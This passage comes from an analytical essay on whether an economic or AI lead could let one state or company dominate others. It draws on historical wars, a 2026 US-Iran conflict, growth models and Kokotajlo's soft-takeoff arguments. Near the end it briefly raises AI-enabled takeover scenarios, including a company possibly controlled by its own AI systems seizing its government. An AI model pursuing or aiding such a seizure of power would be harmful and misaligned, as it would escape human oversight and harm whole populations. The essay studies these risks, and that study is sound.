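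Biddle points out that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and he estimates that at least 600 of them fought back. By comparison, the German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. This is evidence against the common account that air power had already destroyed the Iraqi army or its will to fight. The US Marines mostly used tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights, guns and armour of the newest American tanks, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. This is evidence against another account, which credits those features for the outcome.

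Biddle's own explanation is that the new weapons interacted with a large difference in skill. In the Battle of 73 Easting, an American troop of 9 tanks and 12 other armoured vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis had left tanks above ground with sand piled around them, which made the tanks easier to see and gave little protection, and they had not arranged adequate warning of an attack. The new weapons let the Americans exploit these mistakes with almost no losses. Biddle thinks coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the pre-war forecasts against a competent defence. But with older weapons, the coalition could not have won with so few casualties, even against an army that made the same mistakes.

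He tested this partly by changing the conditions in a computer reconstruction of the battle, which he acknowledges is no substitute for real combat. The comparison with the Marines is stronger evidence, although they also benefited from the air campaign and faced different opponents. Together, the simulation and the comparison make it hard to attribute the outcome of the Gulf War to the technological gap alone.

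Biddle's argument doesn't necessarily mean that a lead in AI is less dangerous. AI might improve planning and training as well as weapons, which would give the leader an advantage in both skill and technology, the two factors Biddle multiplies together. But a follower with slightly older AI could use it to avoid elementary mistakes. That would remove much of what made the 1991 Gulf War so one-sided, even if the leader's weapons were still a generation ahead.

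### The 2026 war with Iran

A more recent test, with AI already in use, is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. By the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, the American economy was more than 80 times the size of Iran's at market exchange rates, or about 16 times after adjusting for price differences. The United States also leads in AI. According to KIOS's *What has the U.S. war with Iran accomplished?* (2026), President Trump's goals included ending Iran's nuclear programme, destroying its military capabilities and changing its regime.

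The lead quickly became firepower. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the software that American forces used to combine intelligence, find targets and match weapons to them. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. A Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. In an earlier exercise, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

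The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its commanders. The American Conservative's *A First Pass at Scoring the Iran War* (2026) cites Pentagon reports that the strikes also destroyed more than two-thirds of Iran's ballistic missile launchers. Iranian missile and drone attacks fell by 90%, though Iran may have been holding some weapons back.

Iran responded by attacking things that its enemies and their partners could not easily protect. It hit targets in Gulf states, including Qatar's largest gas plant, and restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) traces this approach to a 2005 doctrine that spread command among many units so they could keep fighting after losing their leaders. Iran needed only to survive and keep harming its opponents until they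 lost patience.

Fighting had already resumed and the June agreement was falling apart when Shuker and Milburn wrote in mid-July that Iran was dictating the terms of peace, so their judgement was premature. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* argues the opposite and urges the United States and its allies to consolidate their gains and keep Iran weaker than it was in 2023. Iran's economy is under severe strain, and an American naval blockade has closed its ports to normal trade.

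By the start of December, neither the United States nor Iran had got what it wanted. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes a standoff in which American forces escorted tankers while Iran reported ships hitting mines. Salem reports in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that Iran still had hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium hidden. The Republicans had lost both houses of Congress in November, and Vice President Vance named the war as one reason.

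So far in the war, the United States has very successfully used its wealth and AI to carry out air strikes, but it has been much less successful at turning those strikes into political control. Finding targets a hundred times more efficiently did not make the whole force a hundred times stronger, because aircraft, missiles, ships and political tolerance for losses remained limited. The United States also never tried to occupy Iran.

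We shouldn't infer too much from this war about transformative AI. Maven made existing forces faster, but it did not give the United States a new economy, a robot army or a reliable defence against mines and missiles. Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, calls this a familiar kind of war and expects AI to have far more lasting consequences. The war is good evidence that today's sort of AI lead is not enough to subdue a determined regional power, but weak evidence about a country whose industry could produce a thousand times as many interceptors and drones.

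### Patterns and selection

The ratio of total output does not predict the outcomes in these cases. Portugal and Britain imposed themselves on much larger economies, while the United States had an enormous economic lead over Iraq and Iran but did not gain control of either through these wars. A better guide is how much usable force each side could bring to the place where they met, and whether the weaker side could threaten something the stronger side cared about. The Qing government could do little to harm Britain, whereas Stalin could threaten Western Europe and Iran could threaten the oil supply.

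Lasting control also depended on people inside the defeated society. The Spanish relied on local allies and puppet rulers, and Britain left the Qing government in place to carry out the treaties. A leader whose AI systems could handle administration and policing might need less of this help.

A lead also has to last longer than it takes to turn it into dominance. Britain had decades to exploit its advantage over China, and each Opium War took only a few years. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly at about the time its arsenal became large. Someone who predicts that AI will give a state a two-year lead therefore has to show that the state could build and deploy what it needs for dominance in less than two years.

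These patterns are suggestive at best, because historians and essayists tend to choose cases with striking outcomes. Suri, in *State Finance and National Power*, writes that the societies with the most resources have lost to poorer opponents "as often as not", and mentions Athens, Rome, and Britain's victories over France and Spain. One could as easily list rich states that crushed poor ones, and neither list would show how often a lead of a given size becomes control.

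Kokotajlo anticipates this objection and argues that three huge successes from the same small region in the same period can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures. But they had some notable ones. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, four of whom reached Mexico alive. Hernando de Soto's expedition through the same region a decade later founded no colony. The Mapuche in southern Chile destroyed the Spanish towns in their territory around 1600 and remained independent for more than two centuries. Ming China defeated a Portuguese fleet in 1521. These failures make the success rate look much less remarkable.

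Large leads are easiest to overlook when no conflict followed. The United States has had an economy many times the size of Canada's for well over a century without annexing Canada, and no one records this as a failed conquest. A fair sample would include every large lead, whether or not war followed.

Even such a sample would have a serious gap, because no country in history has come close to the 99% of world output that Davidson considers. Britain had about 9% at its industrial peak and, by Maddison's figures, the United States had 27% in 1950.

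## Would growth alone let one country outgrow the rest?

Under ordinary growth, no country would come near 99% of world output for a very long time. Growth in recent history has been roughly exponential, meaning output rises by about the same percentage each year. If two economies grow at the same rate, the larger one stays the same multiple of the smaller. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Even if it grew 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, it would need nearly three centuries to reach 99%. With a 20-point advantage, it would need about thirty years.

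Davidson argues that AGI could make growth speed up as economies get larger, so the biggest economy would also grow fastest. Whether it would outgrow the rest depends on how much growth accelerates and how much of its technology spreads to other countries.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Today a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so it eventually has too few people to operate the extra machines. AGI that could also do physical work would remove this limit. Forethought's essay describes the resulting loop, in which a country uses its output to build more AI systems and robots, which produce more output.

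This loop would make growth fast, but it would not by itself make growth accelerate. As MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, doubling a country's factories, robots and AI systems would double its output. If the larger population of AI systems also found slightly better ways of doing things, output would more than double, and the next doubling would take less time. This is superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises.

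Davidson illustrates it with the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. With *k* = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1, the leader begins by growing at 2% a year and the follower at 1%.

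| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The follower stays exactly 50 years behind the leader, even as the leader's output grows from 2 to 51 times the follower's. For example, the follower reaches an output of 2 in year 50 and an output of 10 in year 90, each 50 years after the leader did.

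In year 50 the equation makes the leader's output infinite, which of course can't happen. The equation can only describe growth up to the point where some physical limit slows it down, and how far the leader gets before then matters a great deal. A little algebra shows how much. If the leader starts out *r* times as large as the follower and its own economy then grows by a factor of *M*, the ratio becomes

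$$R = 1 + (r - 1)M.$$

A country that starts with twice its rival's output must grow 98-fold, with its growth accelerating throughout, before it produces 99% of the two countries' combined output. A country that starts with 51% of the combined output must grow about 2,400-fold to reach the same share.

Davidson says output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to make up the vast majority of the world economy. He finds it plausible that the limits of technology allow output to double in weeks, though that doesn't settle how soon anyone could get near those limits.

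The equation also makes growth depend only on an economy's size, which has been a poor predictor of growth in the past. China produced more than six times as much as Britain in 1820, but Britain grew much faster over the next fifty years. Davidson is describing economies after AGI, when extra output could buy extra researchers and workers directly. Even then, a large country with bad policies or no access to the best AI might not grow faster than a smaller one.

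### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's simple case treats each country as a closed economy. In practice countries trade, so if growth depends on size, it depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States could not outgrow the rest of the world from a starting share of 25% of world output, because the other countries could trade with one another and form a bloc three times as large. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

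He thinks the United States could plausibly get there through its lead in AI. By his estimate, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, going from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%.) The comparison with Britain is generous. By Maddison's estimates, Britain's share less than doubled between 1820 and 1870, and to find an eightfold rise by 1870 you have to start around 1500, long before the first factories. But the United States wouldn't need an eightfold rise. A threefold rise in the ratio would bring it to half of world output, and together with its allies it already has more than half.

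A majority bloc would still depend on outsiders for some things. No country makes advanced chips alone, and Davidson gives the example of the United States having to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, has learned. He replies that the leader might accept this setback. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its output was doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave unless it got terms that preserved its lead.

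This reply depends on the losses being about equal. If the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose only one-third, the leader ends up with less than half:

$$\frac{60/3}{60/3 + 40 \times 2/3} \approx 43\%.$$

If trade were cut off, a leader that depends on a few foreign suppliers for chips might well lose more than those suppliers do, at least at first, and the suppliers would know this. The leader would then fall behind.

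### Diffusion

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. A country behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country has to make itself, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. The equation leaves this out because each country in it grows only through its own efforts.

Davidson expects AI to be hard to keep from rivals, too. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing per answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of any AI they can buy access to, and they can take apart any robot or chip they can obtain.

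Ordinary commerce would spread the technology further. Suppose American companies had abundant AI systems able to do any cognitive work. Those systems would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American company might therefore have its AI direct workers in a German factory to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build more. If several American companies were competing for the factory's business, its owners might also keep most of the profit.

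The American government could forbid such sales, but this would make the United States poorer in the short run and might hand the business to Chinese companies. American companies might instead buy the foreign factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy the technology. Davidson raises these possibilities but leaves them open.

A reader of the Forethought essay replied that leaks could become much rarer once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed entirely by AI systems. Even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, might then outgrow the rest if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The argument about leaks seems right for research secrets, as long as the AI systems are loyal and secure. It is weaker as a reply to the point about German factories,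 where the technology leaves the country because someone sells it.

### The fear of being next

Davidson also considers whether outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the original bloc.

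Davidson suggests several reasons why they might join the bloc anyway. They might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that would not justify a later split, or use AI to make binding commitments to one another. If the bloc were a single country, its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the points about ideology and government the most persuasive.

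The trade objection gives the United States a reason to rely on an alliance, but the point about government doesn't apply to alliances. The United States already belongs to a group that produces more than half of world output, but no government can stop that group from splitting. If the United States grew to produce more than half by itself, it would need the group less, and its allies would have more reason to worry.

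### Unclaimed resources in space

A country might also outgrow the rest by taking resources that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country able to capture the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold, if it didn't run out of raw materials first. A country that controlled most of the solar system's energy would probably control most of its economy too.

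A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources in space, especially if other countries saw what was at stake and tried to stop it. It might get much more if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, or if it convinced others that it would respect their sovereignty on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but a treaty can't physically stop a country that is far enough ahead.

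A temporary lead could become permanent even if countries divided the resources of the solar system in proportion to their output. Suppose one country has 90% of world output because its technology is better. Eventually it runs out of things to discover, and the others catch up. If it has taken 90% of the solar system's resources by then, catching up in technology will not restore the balance.

Davidson tentatively concludes that outgrowing the rest would take a concerted effort to block diffusion. He doubts that the United States would currently make one, because its companies want to sell abroad and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. He thinks it could still happen if a small group took over the country and used obedient AI systems to control its trade. More probably, the United States and its allies could extend their existing controls on chip exports in order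 to outgrow authoritarian countries.

### The RAND model

Sytsma's model for RAND explicitly includes diffusion. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, in which AI can replace human labour completely. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs rather than the size of either. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

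Three gaps between the blocs change over time: how good their AI is (technology quality, Δ*x*), how widely they use it in production (deployment, Δ*z*), and how much computing capacity they have (hardware, Δ*h*). A dot above a symbol means its rate of change.

$$\dot{\Delta x} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\dot{\Delta z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\ 0)$$

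$$\dot{\Delta h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* give the leader a head start that fades after a few months or years. After that, the outcome depends on the other terms.

The technology gap shrinks if *λ*ₓ is negative, because the follower copies and catches up. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap about every five years. If *λ*ₓ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, so the gap grows faster as it widens. The term with *β* represents learning by doing, in which the leader improves its AI by using it widely, as far as its hardware allows.

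The deployment gap widens when the leader's AI is better (*ρ*) and narrows as the follower adopts AI too (*λ*_z, which is always negative). The last term, with *τ*, holds deployment back when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run. The hardware gap widens as the leader invests its extra income (Δ*y*) in chips and data centres (*μ*), and narrows as the follower builds its own (*λ*_h).

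Whether a lead dies away or grows depends on the balance between these forces. When there is enough hardware and investment adjusts quickly, the gaps widen if either

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z > 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z.$$

For example, let *λ*ₓ and *λ*_z both be −0.2, so that catching up is fairly rapid. Their product is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though the follower is copying quickly. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, because using AI improves it and improving it leads to more use. When hardware is scarce, the leader can also pull away by spending its extra income on chips, which let it use more AI, learn more and earn more.

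### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with investment adjusting either quickly or slowly. Across these eight settings, 20% to 24% of the runs converged, meaning the lead eventually died away, and 39% to 62% reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

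Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. Slow investment mostly delayed extreme gaps.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive *λ*ₓ, meaning that technology was self-reinforcing. In 80 of the other 82, the leader got there by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the remaining two through the development flywheel alone. Sytsma reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

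He then tested two responses the follower could make once the leader was five times richer. One, which he calls full-stack denial, slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, limits the spread of the leader's AI to other markets. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below a hundredfold through year 20, counting only runs in which the gap would otherwise have grown that large.

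| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Late denial therefore worked well against a lead built on investment but rarely against one built on self-improving AI. Acting early raised the success rate of strong denial against self-improving AI to about 25%. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength, but this doesn't always hold. Without self-reinforcing technology, tripling the strength of late denial raised its success rate from 30% to 93%, although this result comes from only about 80 runs.

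It's also hard to see how a follower would carry out strong denial. Restricting a richer country's access to chips requires control over something that country can't make or buy elsewhere. The United States and its allies now hold most of that control, and they are also ahead in AI.

### How much depends on one range

These shares describe how often an outcome occurred among the parameter values Sytsma chose to sample, and one choice largely determines the result, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities.

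He drew *λ*ₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of the runs. A positive *λ*ₓ means that technology is self-reinforcing and, with the other ranges he used, guarantees that the lead grows, so those runs could not converge. The other 38% or so could go either way, and more than half of them converged.

The same arithmetic separates the two kinds of run. About 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5.5% of the rest. Someone who keeps Sytsma's other assumptions but gives self-reinforcing technology a probability *p* should therefore expect a hundredfold gap with a probability of roughly

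$$0.055 + 0.72p.$$

This is about 51% at *p* = 0.625, the value implied by the sampling, and about 13% at *p* = 0.1. We can't determine from the simulations which value of *p* is reasonable, and that is most of what people disagree about.

The upper limit of 0.50 is largely a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in performance every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. He then assumes that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains a lasting advantage, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53. This number is a difference between two growth rates, but the model uses it as the rate at which the gap itself compounds, and it isn't obvious which way this substitution biases the results. At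 0.50, the logarithm of the ratio between the two countries' technology levels doubles every 1.4 years if nothing else affects it, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold in less than three years.

Davidson's point about diffusion also suggests letting the model's catch-up rate rise with the gap between countries. Copying may get relatively easier the further behind a country is, because there is more to copy. Sytsma holds the rate constant, but notes that letting it rise with the gap would make leads level off at some very large but finite size.

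In Sytsma's model, the two blocs do not trade goods, form alliances or fight. Third countries play no part, and the AI systems always do what their operators want. Sytsma does not claim that a decisive economic advantage would let the leader compel others by force.

In the model, rapid copying doesn't always erase a lead, so diffusion alone can't be relied on to close the gap. Dominance was rare without self-improving AI, even under generous assumptions about learning and reinvestment. A hundredfold gap within 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. No large economy has ever sustained anything like that, so the result depends on whether explosive growth is possible.

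### The dispute over explosive growth

Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. One of their main reasons is that the tasks AI can't do would limit total output. Suppose an economy needs many tasks in fixed proportions and AI makes 90% of them free. Everyone can then move to the remaining 10%, so output rises tenfold and stops there. For output to rise a hundredfold, AI would have to make 99% of the tasks free. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones develop a more general version of this argument, in which growth depends on what is essential but hard to improve.

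AI could make some goods almost free without raising GDP very much. Something similar happened in farming, which became much more productive over the past century. People wanted only so much food, so farming now accounts for less than 1% of American output. This is closely related to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of industries with slow productivity growth to take up more and more of the economy.

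The limit disappears if AI and robots can do everything. The argument is therefore strongest against people who expect explosive growth from AI that still needs human help, and weakest against those who expect it from AGI as Davidson defines it, which includes physical labour. But law or preference might reserve some tasks for humans, and these could become a large share of measured output even if they were a small share of what a country needed to build.

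Research could also run into bottlenecks. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With their parameters, productivity grows 1.25% a year when the research workforce grows 4% a year, and sustaining ten times that productivity growth would require research effort to grow 40% a year. They calculate that a thousandfold increase in effort over ten years would be more than enough for a century of progress in a decade, but they raise this to ten-thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They consider such progress more likely than not because they expect AI research effort to grow at least ten-billionfold in the decade after it matches human effort.

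The large safety margin depends on extra thinking continuing to help. A drug trial takes months however many researchers analyse the results, and a laboratory can run only so many experiments at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could choose better experiments, learn more from old data and replace some experiments with simulations. But they also describe an alternative model in which researchers gradually run out of work to do in parallel. In this model, a ten-millionfold increase in effort raises technological growth only to about 20% a year, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they accept that their conclusion is then no longer clear. Such growth would be extraordinary, but far from the limitless acceleration in Davidson's equation.

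Most published forecasts are about AI less capable than AGI. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collects estimates of how much AI will raise the level of GDP, mostly over about ten years. They range from about 1% (the economist Daron Acemoglu) to 7% (Goldman Sachs) to as much as 45% (a paper for the Bank for International Settlements). Acemoglu gets his low figure by multiplying the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over in a decade, about 5%, by average cost savings of about 15%. He took the savings from studies of early AI tools, so his figure may be too low for present systems even if his method is right.

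These forecasts all assume that AI replaces human labour only partly. The White House cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) makes a similar distinction between AI tools that assist people and AI agents that work and copy themselves without people. A forecast of 1% and a forecast of explosive growth may therefore both be reasonable, because they are about different technologies.

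Recent output figures don't show how much AI will raise growth either. The White House calculates that AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and says this seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. But the investment figure counts money spent on building AI, whereas the forecasts concern what people will gain by using it. A data centre adds to GDP during construction even if it later turns out to be useless. American investment in railways peaked at 2.6% of GDP in 1854, and explosive growth did not follow.

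The investment boom doesn't show that AI will succeed. Higher productivity would be more relevant evidence, but it usually comes late. The White House notes that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s, so weak productivity growth now would not show that AI has failed.

GDP may also be the wrong measure for a contest between states. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect factories, machines and infrastructure to grow rapidly, but they point out that cost disease could keep GDP growth much slower. A country might produce many times more robots and chips while spending most of its income on health care, housing and other services that AI had barely made cheaper. An economist could then correctly predict modest GDP growth and still badly underestimate how much military equipment the country could build.

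## How large a technological lead would be enough, and could it be kept?

A country that can't outgrow the rest of the world might still overpower it with better technology. The lead it would need depends on how fast technology is changing. For much of history, a state whose weapons were thirty years ahead of its rivals' may not have had an overwhelming advantage. But in the twentieth century, military aircraft went from the first flimsy models to fast metal fighters in thirty years.

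Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, applied this observation to AI. He was replying to people who expected AI to improve gradually in many places at once and concluded that no single project could get far enough ahead to take over. For the sake of argument, he accepted Paul Christiano's forecast of a soft takeoff, a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project or system would become able to gain a DSA.

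### The argument from speed

Kokotajlo first claims that a thirty-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. He compares states using Elo ratings, the chess ranking system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 90% of the time. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have outrated the whole world of thirty years earlier by at least 400 points. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter aircraft could keep shooting down aircraft thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. He argues that no state took over the world this way because none got thirty years ahead of the other great powers.

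If progress runs ten times faster, three years should bring as much change as thirty did. If it runs a hundred times faster, under four months would be enough. Kokotajlo thinks leads of this size are common, and that a heavily funded technology project is often about a year ahead of its closest rival.

Kokotajlo also expects leaks to increase only a little, even if research speeds up enormously, because people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thinks a leading project could survive for five years or so without selling its technology, if a funder covered its losses. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept covering the losses.

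Critics had told him that a project could pull ahead only by discovering more than the rest of the world combined. He answers with a toy model in which each project can use all public discoveries plus the ones it has made and kept secret. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 500 discoveries a year, the leading project makes 12 that it keeps secret, and its nearest rival makes 10. After five years the leader can use 2,560 discoveries and the rival 2,550. The leader's advantage grows by two discoveries a year, although it makes only a small share of the total.

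The model is an answer to the critics, but it shows only that a secretive project can get ahead. In this example, the leader has just 0.4% more discoveries to work with than its rival. Kokotajlo notes that the gap would grow much faster if discoveries helped a project make more of them. How much faster depends on what share of the useful discoveries is secret.

He describes one way this could happen. The leading companies stop publishing, and spying, sales and leaks cut the best company's lead from a year to six months. By then, he says, six months of progress equals 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, however, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well short of thirty years.

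### Would thirty years have been enough?

Kokotajlo guesses, for example, that if all of Germany in 1939 were moved back to 1910, it would rate about 400 points higher than the entire world.

One reader objected that this Germany would quickly run out of supplies. The real Germany imported well over half its oil in 1938 and relied on foreign trade for many other materials. In 1910 the rest of the world could not have supplied the quantity or quality of fuel and steel that a mechanised army needed, or made spare parts for its tanks or aircraft. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could conquer Western Europe before its economy collapsed, or spend a year or two reorganising the economy first. The reader expected the tanks to run out of fuel before the conquest was complete. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right and that he was no historian.

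It is hard to say who is right about the first campaign, since no army of 1910 had a defense against tanks supported by dive bombers. But the claim covers the whole world, including the United States, and a war on that scale would last long enough for supplies to matter. The premise that a thirty-year lead would be enough is therefore plausible for a large state that can supply its own war industry, but doubtful for one that can't.

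It is even more doubtful that such a lead would be enough for a company. An aircraft manufacturer sent back thirty years could not buy the right alloys, electronics or fuel. Similarly, an AI company might have the equivalent of a thirty-year lead in software while the chips, robots and factories available to it were no better than anyone else's. Its lead would then be much less useful than that of a country thirty years ahead in everything.

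Kokotajlo's thirty-year figure comes from comparing great powers with the world, and he accepted a reader's point that a smaller actor would need a longer lead.

### Britain's attempt to keep its machines

Britain, the first industrial country, tried to keep its technology to itself, as one would expect if a thirty-year lead would have been so valuable. From 1718 it was illegal to recruit skilled British workers for foreign industry, and between 1750 and 1785 Parliament banned the export of one type of textile machine and tool after another.

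The bans did not work for long. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 with the designs memorized. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the type in England. William Cockerill, another Englishman, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. David Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) describes how the authorities struggled to enforce these laws. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and ended the machinery ban in 1843.

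Britain's lead in cotton lasted about two decades, which is long but less than Kokotajlo's thirty years. He replies that an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project does. That seems right, since a laboratory would have to keep its secrets for only a few years and from far fewer people. On the other hand, someone who steals a trained AI model gets a working copy, whereas Slater had to rebuild the machines from memory with local craftsmen.

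### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later decided that his argument contained a serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He had confused the number of secret ideas a project has with its clock-time lead. If *G* is the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, and *v* is the number of ideas the follower gains each year, then the clock-time lead is roughly

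$$T = \frac{G}{v}.$$

When everyone's progress speeds up, *v* rises, so *T* shrinks unless *G* grows just as fast.

He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If both projects keep all their ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is like a strong wind blowing equally on both cars and providing 90% of the acceleration. The leading car still gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

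For example, suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is one year ahead. Progress then speeds up until the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year. By then the leader has made another 100 secret discoveries and the follower has made none. The lead has doubled to 200 ideas, but it has shrunk from a year to about ten weeks, because the follower could now acquire 200 ideas in that time.

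The lead a project needs, measured in years, also shrinks as progress speeds up, which is why the original argument seemed so strong. But the leader always needs the same stock of secret ideas, equal to about thirty years of industrial-era progress. If progress is *s* times as fast as in the industrial era, the required lead is 30/*s* years, but the follower gains *s* times as many ideas in each of those years.

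If 10% of all progress is the leader's own and stays secret, building up such a stock would take 300 industrial-era years' worth of progress. That would take three years at 100 times the industrial-era speed, or 30 years at ten times. If the share is 30%, it would take one year or ten years, respectively. These figures understate the time the leader would need, because they assume that the follower discovers nothing by itself. They are consistent with Kokotajlo's revised view that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a DSA.

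He still held that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff and that such leads are fairly common, but he withdrew his argument that a project would have a reasonable chance of keeping one. A known leader attracts talent and investment, learns from its users, and can lobby for rules that hold back competitors, all of which could help it stay ahead. But he thought these forces would have to be very strong to offset the automatic shrinking of its lead. In a later comment he still predicted that a decisive strategic advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

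### States and companies

Kokotajlo was surprised that Christiano agreed with him about states. Christiano said it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He objected instead to the idea that a company could do it.

Christiano's reason is mostly financial. A company that sells its technology can spend the revenue on more research and computers, so one that hoards its technology falls behind. A company can live on investors' money for five years today, but if AI made the economy grow very fast, investors who could afford to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later. If computing power matters most, a project with more of it than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending.

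A company can get around this by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government can get around it by taxing the whole economy and spending the money on a secret project, which would then grow with the economy without selling anything. That is a reason to expect any decisive lead to involve a state. Kokotajlo worried that a company, perhaps already under the control of its AI systems, would take over its government rather than fight it.

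### How far behind are the followers now?

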